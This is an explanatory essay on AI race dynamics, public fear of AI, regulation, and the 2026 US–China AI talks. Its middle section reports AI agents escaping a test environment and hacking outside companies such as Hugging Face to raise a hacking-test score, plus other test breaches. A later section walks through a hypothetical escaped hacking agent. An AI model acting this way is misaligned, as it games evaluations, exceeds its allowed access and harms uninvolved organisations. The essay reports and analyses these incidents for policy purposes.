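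Experts disagree about whether AI favours attack. It might help people design biological weapons or break into computer networks, but it can also find and repair the weaknesses that hackers use. The largest question is whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by removing a country's ability to retaliate, either by locating its submarines and mobile missiles or by running a missile shield without gaps. James Fearon, in the same collection, thinks this is unlikely because the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems or find other ways to deliver a warhead, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. His reasoning is persuasive for AI that exists or is easy to imagine. Rendall and colleagues object that people trying to foresee what a superintelligence could do may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

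Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders will act on what they believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. European generals acted on mistaken beliefs before 1914. If Fearon is correct but a government does not believe him, AI still belongs in the doubly dangerous box.

### The case for racing

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the arguments about racing to one rest on models, historical comparisons and judgement.

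Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in June 2024. He feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent and dominate everyone else. He also thought that a comfortable American lead would make AI safer, because neither the United States nor China would dare to slow down if they were level. With a lead, he argued, the United States could take time for extra safety work at the most dangerous stage and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

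The other main argument against a pause is that it would be hard to verify. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used Wu's announcement to argue that a pause would give China an enormous advantage. A government that paused would need to know that its rival had too, and software is easy to hide. Inspectors could watch large data centres, but better algorithms may eventually let people build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware. In the game from the first section, a government that holds back alone gets a terrible payoff, and inspection can do little to raise p, the estimated chance that the rival will hold back too.

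Sarah Kreps argues for a fast and open race to AGI. She thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments are guessing what their rivals have, and that such a race would shorten it. Her argument depends on openness, but governments that expect a decisive advantage have a strong reason to keep their progress secret. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that fast competition already makes companies cut corners on safety.

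Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on China letting the United States pull ahead without attacking, and then giving in to American pressure. American leaders would have to use their lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator in the United States.

### Three assumptions behind deregulation

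Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that the United States and China are racing, and asks whether removing safety rules would make either country more secure. He calls removing them the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums up the policy as winning first and dealing with the problems later. The policy makes sense only if a brief speedup produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow companies down enough to matter, and being first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

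Abiri thinks all three are false. Rivals catch up through cheaper computing, published research, leaks and researchers who change jobs. He argues that clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and compares them with the environmental standards that encouraged electric cars. Weak rules leave a country more exposed to disinformation, engineered diseases and eventually AI that nobody can control. When each government drops its rules because the other might, both face the added dangers and neither keeps a lead. He calls this mutually assured deregulation.

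The argument is a good reply to those who cite China as a reason to reject small safety requirements. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who expects AI systems to take over AI research and improve themselves very quickly. If that happens, a lead of a few months could be decisive even though every earlier lead disappeared. The comparison with cars also leaves the second assumption open, because a rule requiring long testing before each release could slow AI companies considerably. If rules burden companies as little as Abiri believes, a country can adopt them without its rival's cooperation.

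### A model of a self-interested pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a state would stop racing out of self-interest. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if it loses safely to a rival that takes everything. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which means a loss of C for both states. A winner that paused has no such risk, but pausing makes a state less likely to win against one that races.

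If two evenly matched states both pause, with the model's uncertainty setting at 0.1, each has a half chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races against a paused rival wins 82 percent of the time, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), where C is how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good victory is. That payoff is below 0.5 when C is above about 1.6, so C only has to pass that level for each state to prefer a mutual pause to cheating on it.

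Pausing is much harder to justify when the rival races. The rival will probably win, so pausing lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 percent to about 12. According to the equations, if two states are evenly matched, each will pause against a racing rival only if C is above 8.9. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the game between them is a stag hunt, in which each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause.

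| Situation | Both race if C is below | Each pauses whatever the other does if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Same, but the result depends more on luck (uncertainty 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |

More luck makes restraint easier because racing buys less. The state that races alone now wins 68 percent of the time instead of 82.

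States behave differently when one is ahead. If the winner takes everything and the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice, the leader will pause even if its rival races once C is above about 1. The rival will join the pause only if C is above 3.7. Between those values, the leader pauses and the rival races to catch up, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. If the United States is the leader, Beijing's fear of losing control of AI matters more than Washington's.

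Roussel and colleagues argue that such fear is growing, but nearly all their evidence is Western. It includes American polls, open letters by researchers, and Biden's executive order of 2023, which Trump revoked in 2025. They chose the 15 percent figure themselves, based on surveys of researchers who were guessing. The model also assumes that pausing removes the danger completely and that somebody always builds superintelligence eventually, so its "moratorium" is closer to a slow and perfectly safe race. It leaves out cheating and inspection. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper does refute the claim that pausing is always against a state's interest, but its model cannot show whether either government's real fears are above the thresholds.

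### Losing, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues list three ways a race with China to superintelligence could go wrong for the United States. The United States could lose, it could provoke a war, or either country could build a system that nobody controls.

The first argument against racing is the weakest, because a country that stays out is even less likely to win. It counts only if American restraint would lead China to hold back too, as the spiral model predicts. The third is stronger, because making a system safe takes time, and a race leaves less time for it and makes it harder for the two countries to work on it together. Schmidt, who had chaired the 2021 commission, warned with two co-authors in 2025 that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit chance of losing control.

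War could break out because governments cannot count AI capabilities as they once counted missiles by satellite. Two rivals may each believe they are ahead and expect to win. A government that sees its rival about to gain a decisive advantage may also prefer to attack early, as German leaders preferred war in 1914 to war in 1917. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this is likely soon, because most leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. They think the danger would rise sharply if one side's AI were visibly improving itself, and they worry about a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

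Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, writes that a state can try to prevent such an attack by protecting its data centres, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring its rival. Protection is expensive and may leave gaps, and threats work poorly against untraceable sabotage or hacking. Reassurance is hard between governments that distrust each other, but Mueller thinks it is necessary because states sometimes start disastrous wars when peace looks hopeless, as Japan did in 1941. He advises the United States to stop overselling the military power of AGI, though he admits that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to keep doing so.

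Rivals can take some precautions without trusting each other. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing methods for controlling AI for the same reason. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own AI whatever the other does. But methods that make an AI model obey instructions can also make it more useful, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more powerful. A government that mainly feared China might therefore refuse to share such methods.

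## Fear of AI itself and the calls to regulate it

Many people who build AI have said publicly that they fear it. Their first warnings, in 2023, led mostly to promises. The warnings of 2026 followed real break-ins by AI agents and had more support within the industry, but President Trump rejected the main request, for a slower pace. Europe and several American states have binding rules, which mostly require companies to assess and report risks. Fear of catastrophe was only one reason legislators passed them.

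### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading company paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

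In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The statement proposed no policy, so signing it did not commit anyone to a particular action.

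Governments began to act after these warnings. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, and in October President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. His order also covered discrimination, privacy and jobs, and ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, so the warnings were probably one of several causes. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

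Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the extinction statement, but in a January 2026 essay he complained that the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 had often sounded like religion or science fiction (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares studying the dangers of AI on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

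He is probably right about laboratory work, but researchers could have used the time for other work. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes the science of verifying what AI companies do as nascent. Researchers could have started on it in 2023 without a better model to study.

### Break-ins and the employees' letter

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the internet. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents hacked into at least two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get a higher score on a test of hacking skill. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the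 attack. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. The incidents were good evidence that agents will sometimes attack targets outside their task, which until then had mostly been a prediction. They were weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe, which also depends on how capable such agents become and how well companies learn to contain them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

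A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories. Willison (2026) names OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. By mid-September nearly 1,400 people had signed.

Employees of frontier US AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down. In a reply quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company but said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The word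 "pace" was milder than "pause". A comment by Daniel Eth, reproduced in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to it.

Axios calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. In the first section's version of that game, arming alone is worth 5, mutual restraint 4, mutual arming 2 and holding back alone 0. A penalty can make restraint worthwhile. If a regulator imposes a fine worth 2 on every company that races, racing alone is worth 3 and racing together is worth 0. Holding back is then the better choice whenever there is any chance that the others will too. The regulator must be able to tell who is racing, which is why the signatories wanted tools for that first. But an American regulator could not fine a Chinese company for racing in China.

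### A slower pace and a lead over China

On 8 September the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote in posts that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives" (reproduced in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Four days later Amodei published his essay, in which he asked the whole industry to slow down.

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement), and he had seen from the Hugging Face attack what a badly aligned group of agents could do. He worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Pacing, as he uses the term, means that companies would take enough time to make their models safe and outsiders would confirm that they had. It does not mean halting training.

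His plan has three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

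Amodei fears the technology, but he also strongly fears a Chinese lead in it. Anthropic had already argued that democracies must lead in AI. In a passage quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei writes that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" to the United States and the world, because China could dominate democracies militarily even if it kept its AI under control. He therefore thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he also wants that lead to be "as large as possible". He would keep advanced chips from China, act against smuggling, and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American ones without permission (unauthorised distillation).

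American companies lose their lead over China if they use it for safety work. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before models become critically capable, but Epoch AI estimates that the lead averages seven months, so using all of it would gain less than a year. The United States could get the rest by lengthening its lead or by persuading China to slow down too. Amodei proposes both, although the measures that would hold China back also give Beijing less reason to cooperate.

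China's Foreign Ministry complained of fearmongering, and the state-run *Global Times* called the Anthropic CEO's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Leicht and Singer think China's position may change if its own companies begin to see signs of catastrophic risk in their models.

The conflict between Amodei's two aims may be smaller than it looks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies. Chinese companies learn from American models, published methods and sometimes stolen secrets. If American companies held each model back for another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months' worth of models to learn from, and the gap might hardly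 change. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones.

If that is right, the United States could slow down by more than its present lead, even without an agreement. But releasing models later would not slow their development, because the companies would keep improving them in private. Limits on computing power or on automated research would slow it, and ChinaTalk expects that the United States would then lose part of its lead, though probably not all of it. The estimate of how China would do without American models is also a guess, because that situation has never existed.

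Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control and then treating it as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. This is not quite fair, because Amodei's passage on China begins with the risk that Chinese projects will lose control of AI, and raises military domination only as what could happen if they keep it. Bauschard's question about what a lead consists of is harder to answer. China might have a slightly better model and still lack the factories, energy and trained forces to dominate anyone, so a small Chinese lead would not necessarily be dangerous.

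### How companies and Trump responded

Altman and Musk said the same day that they agreed with Amodei, and Altman told *Fortune* that he would delay OpenAI's initial public offering until at least 2027 because of safety concerns (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). Alberto adds in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support and that Altman promised to admit independent evaluators too.

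Even with agreement in principle, the industry has no standard for what counts as a proper pace, as Leicht and Singer point out. It could limit what models can do, how much computing power companies use, or how they divide it between serving customers and building new systems. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also break antitrust law, which is meant to stop companies from restricting supply together. The government would have to permit such an agreement and make it binding, since one company that refused could leave almost as much risk as before.

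Trump rejected calls for more AI regulation. On 13 September he said that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. The next day he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "HOAX", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a 'Hoax'*. He also argued that the government already had enough power over AI companies, that AI could do more for the economy than oil, and that "whoever wins AI wins".

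Trump and Amodei both want the US to stay ahead of China in AI, but they disagree about whether AI is dangerous in American hands. Trump has also been more relaxed than Amodei about China, since he has been willing to sell it some advanced Nvidia chips.

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told the AI companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". This advice does not help a company that expects its competitors to carry on, because their models could be dangerous too.

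Senator Bernie Sanders called the executives' agreement a start. He and Representative Greg Casar had already announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI until a new regulator set safety rules. Senator Ted Cruz, whose committee would handle much AI legislation, has said he wants guardrails but that slowing AI down is an "impossible endeavor". Leicht and Singer think Congress is unlikely to act in time.

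### Binding rules and promises

The European Union has the strongest powers over frontier AI. Its AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them. Makers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, examine a model and fine its maker up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

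Fear of catastrophe played a limited part in the European Union's AI Act. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it was mainly a product-safety law about particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The preamble mentions weapons and loss of human control, but also discrimination, false information and harm to democratic processes.

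California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, deals more directly with catastrophe. It requires large developers to publish how they deal with risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. New York adopted a law similar to SB 53 in December 2025. Illinois has also enacted an AI law, SB 315, and California added more in September 2026.

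Voters gave American politicians many other reasons to act on AI in 2026. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) describes alarm in both parties about data centres that take up farmland, use water and raise electricity bills. Barack Obama advised Democrats to campaign on children's safety and lost jobs as well as on safety plans. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reports that more than 200 economists and AI experts called for action on economic disruption in July, and that a moratorium on new data centres was becoming a mainstream idea among Democrats. Such a moratorium could slow AI down even if most of its supporters were concerned about their electricity bills.

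Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and those terms do not limit the pace of development. He had called the fear of AI a hoax two weeks earlier, so it is unlikely that he signed because he had suddenly changed his mind. The accord gave him something to show worried voters in an election year without a law that might slow the companies down.

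The accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay, while the European Union took more than five years to get from a proposal to enforcement. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a day to say hello. In his September essay he concluded that companies should agree on voluntary standards while legislators work, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Companies can make such promises quickly, but they can drop them just as quickly.

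### What the public wants

Polls show widespread unease about AI. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 10 percent were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant AI developed more slowly. The Gallup question is more useful because respondents had to weigh rules against slower development.

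The best comparison between countries is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each. They showed people pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, relied on either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. Because the researchers combined these features at random, they could measure how much each one changed people's choices.

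People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, which implies a split of about 56 to 44 percent. The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large.

| | Safety or innovation | National or international rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain, Germany** | Safety, strongly | International |
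| **United States** | Safety, strongly | No clear preference |
| **Brazil, South Africa** | Safety, somewhat less strongly | International |
| **India** | Safety, modestly | International |
| **China** | Leaned towards safety, but the result could be chance | National |

Public interest in international rules was lowest in the two countries whose cooperation matters most. Rivalry is a plausible reason, though the survey did not test it.

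People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly. This is a correlation, because the researchers could not assign fears at random. The proposals were about AI at work, in policing and in warfare, so the study provides little evidence about fear of extinction. The study took place seven months before OpenAI disclosed the break-ins.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology made no difference to these preferences. By contrast, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed earlier telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany, from June 2023, and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. The results may differ because the German interviews asked about a real law on which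 parties had taken positions, while Lundgren and Tallberg used hypothetical proposals.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 Americans and Britons, some of whom read headlines about AI destroying humanity. The headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but all groups remained much more worried about immediate harms. A rise in concern on the day of a survey also does not establish lasting support for a law.

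There is less evidence about the effect of mentioning China. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more reluctant to cooperate with it against a common threat. If AI works the same way, Amodei's language about China could weaken support for the third step of his plan. But the study was about the public, and a few leaders would decide whether to negotiate.

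### Self-interest, distraction and bad rules

The most common objection to the warnings is that they serve the companies that issue them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in keeping the rankings as they are. Quartz also read Amodei's January essay partly as a positioning statement, and Sacks suspected that the companies feared being sued if someone used their products in a damaging cyberattack.

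A self-interested warning can still be true, so it makes more sense to look at what people give up when they issue one. Signing the 2023 statement required no sacrifice. Delaying a sale of shares or letting outsiders watch how a company trains its models requires more, though Altman could still change his mind about the delay. Coxon gave up a job. Sacks's suspicion even supports liability law, because it implies that the threat of lawsuits makes companies more careful.

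Karpf accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but objects to companies regulating themselves. That objection is a reason for governments to set the pace of AI development. Rules can still favour incumbents if only rich companies can afford to comply. Laws such as California's reduce this problem by placing their main duties on the largest developers.

Other critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. When the pause letter appeared in 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that regulators should deal with exploited workers, copied data and the concentration of power instead of imagined future minds. Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence that the public is not distracted in this way, since the extinction headlines did not make people less worried about immediate harms. Legislators may be more easily diverted,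 because their time is limited and a bill on one danger can delay a bill on another. But California also passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025, shortly after SB 53, following reports of suicides by teenagers who had used chatbots.

The third objection is that frightened legislators write poor rules. Newsom vetoed California's stricter bill on the grounds that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give people a false sense of security. Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned against an "emergency session" of Congress. They have a point, since there is no agreed way to measure pace, and a limit based on computing power may soon be out of date.

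Waiting to regulate AI is a problem because companies hold most of the evidence about how their models behave, and governments will not learn much until a law makes companies share it. Requiring companies to report incidents and let evaluators in is useful even if the worst fears about AI are wrong, and legislators can change the requirements later.

A rule can also address the most visible danger but not a larger one. The test ban of 1963 ended most fallout but allowed the arms race to continue through underground tests. The voluntary reviews in Trump's order of June 2026 start 30 days before release. That would be too late to prevent an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents escaped from a test inside OpenAI.

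### The nuclear analogy

Much of the debate draws on nuclear history. The extinction statement listed AI alongside nuclear war, and in the same month OpenAI's leaders suggested an international body like the one that inspects nuclear plants. Falcucci notes that Amodei refers to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the American–Soviet negotiations that began in 1969. Alberto compares the executives and Trump to Oppenheimer and Truman.

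Scholars disagree about how much nuclear analogies help. Gibbons thinks the comparison with the Manhattan Project misleads politicians, and the project's history supports some caution, since it continued after the German threat that prompted it had ended. Hatz is more favourable in a 2025 review of such analogies, arguing that nuclear history can still be useful where the technologies differ, for example by showing how earlier plans failed and by making ambitious proposals easier to take seriously.

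The differences are large.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Who builds it** | Governments | Companies, for paying customers |
| **What inspectors can find** | Mines, reactors, missiles and test explosions | Large data centres and chips, but software is easy to hide |
| **Evidence of catastrophe** | Two destroyed cities | Small incidents and forecasts |
| **Value in peacetime** | Mainly deterrence and prestige | Useful in medicine, science and most kinds of office work |

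The third row matters most for the argument about fear. In 1946 American and Soviet leaders agreed that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, though they disagreed about almost everything else. In 2026 Trump denied that the worst dangers of AI were real. Fear of a technology restrains governments most when both sides feel it. Scientists who say AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons are asking governments to assume a shared fear that does not yet exist.

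The nuclear analogy is more useful for the details of regulation. Amodei's embedded evaluators would do a job inside AI companies similar to the one inspectors did outside missile factories under the 1987 treaty. The Baruch Plan shows the risk of asking the weaker side to make its concessions first. Neither comparison requires AI to be as destructive as a hydrogen bomb.

Comparing AI to the bomb can also backfire, as Boyer thought the atomic scientists' 1946 campaign did. Warning that AI could dominate the world can backfire in the same way, because anyone who believes the warning has a reason to want AI first. Amodei's essay contains both the warning and the wish to stay ahead, while Trump's position relied only on that wish.

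## The US–China talks on AI risk in 2026

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to keep discussing the risks of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In November, according to the American treasury secretary, their presidents also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. These agreements do not limit what either country may build, and they give neither country a way to check on the other. They could still make an accident less likely to lead to war, which was also the purpose of the 1963 hotline.

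### From Beijing to Washington

In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in War on the Rocks). This was an easy promise because few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. They agreed that their governments should hold talks on it, according to *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026). *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that they signed nothing. The first round took place in September, shortly before the two presidents met in Washington (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The break-ins that OpenAI disclosed in July cannot have prompted the plan for talks, which dates from May, but they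 may help to explain why the two governments added a channel for incidents.

On the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump said he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Xi called for AI safeguards at the summit (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). Two days later, both governments announced the incident channel and faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

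The two governments described their agreements differently. The American wording given below for September comes from a White House fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **September: talks** | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November | The two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent its misuse |
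| **September: control** | Nothing on human control | "AI must be kept under human control" |
| **November: control** | Spoken only: humans take part in military decisions | AI should always remain under human control; nothing on military decisions |
| **November: rules** | Spoken only: some guardrails would be good | More communication and coordination on safety risks |

The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Chinese accounts in English still used "AI" in November. The difference could matter because officials using the incident channel would have to agree on which events to report. For example, a criminal's use of an ordinary chatbot to break into a bank would be an AI incident but would be hard to call a superintelligence incident.

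### What was agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for their countries' overall relationship. The same day, they and Vladimir Putin promised talks on reducing nuclear risks in a joint declaration that does not mention AI (Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026)).

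Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was at the meeting, told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. By 28 November neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Xi's public words about human control are consistent with Bessent's account but too general to confirm it.

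The evidence is even weaker for the agreement on "minimum guardrails" reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The phrase comes from an interview Trump gave NBC. According to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which took its account from Reuters, he said that he and Xi thought it would be good to have guardrails, at least minimal ones. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions. This is a first-hand account of a view Trump thought he and Xi shared, but it does not describe any particular rule.

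Trump's other remarks are hard to reconcile. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". But according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), he said after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He could mean that each country should make its own rules, or that the two should agree on rules without a global body, but he has not said which.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The White House had promised another exchange under the dialogue by November. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's reported remarks mentions one, so it is unclear from them whether the exchange took place.

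### What human involvement would mean

Bessent's account contains two different standards. He said humans should be involved in any military decision, but also that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first standard would forbid a drone from choosing its own target, while the second would allow it if the strike was not major, and nobody has said what counts as major.

"Involved" is also vague. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target picked by software is involved, but may do little more than press a button. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. He said the Chinese armed forces want AI to decide faster than their opponents, which gives them a reason to keep human review short. The United States has a similar incentive.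 In September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced a new command to expand the use of AI and drones.

People can also make a terrible decision because an AI system has misinformed them. War on the Rocks says that in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran, a false intelligence report written by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China. If that is right, requiring human involvement would not have removed the danger, because the report could have misled whoever made the decision.

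The nuclear promise of 2024 is much narrower, since it covers one decision that very few people can make. The new promise could apply to thousands of weapons and officers, and an outsider cannot tell from watching a drone whether a person approved its attack.

### Why these are not arms control

The September agreements do not cap the computing power that companies use to train a model or let inspectors into data centres to check, as an arms control agreement on AI might. War on the Rocks points out that they would not hold back either country's AI development or change the balance between the two, and that they have no means of enforcement or verification. The military agreement comes closer to arms control because it would restrict how armies use AI. But since it is unwritten and undefined, neither government could show that the other had broken it.

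The dialogue and the incident channel are therefore confidence-building measures, like the hotline. Such measures can grow over time. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up permanent centres to exchange messages about nuclear risks, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' role to cyber incidents. Governments may also use such channels to make accusations, as President Obama did on 31 October 2016 when he used the hotline to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

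Confidence-building measures are easy to abandon too. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

### An incident, step by step

Neither government has published a procedure for the AI channel, so the following example is hypothetical. Suppose an American company is testing a hacking agent that escapes and breaks into the computers of a Chinese port. The channel would have to work roughly as follows.

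1. The company notices, stops the agent and traces where it went.
2. It tells the American government, which decides to inform Beijing.
3. American officials send the time of the break-in, the addresses the agent used and a way to recognise any copies it left behind.
4. Chinese engineers compare this with their own records, disconnect the affected machines and report what they find.
5. Both governments refrain from retaliating in the meantime.

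Without a message, Chinese officials would see a skilled intrusion from American servers into a port that their navy might need in a war. During a crisis over Taiwan, they could easily take it for the start of an attack.

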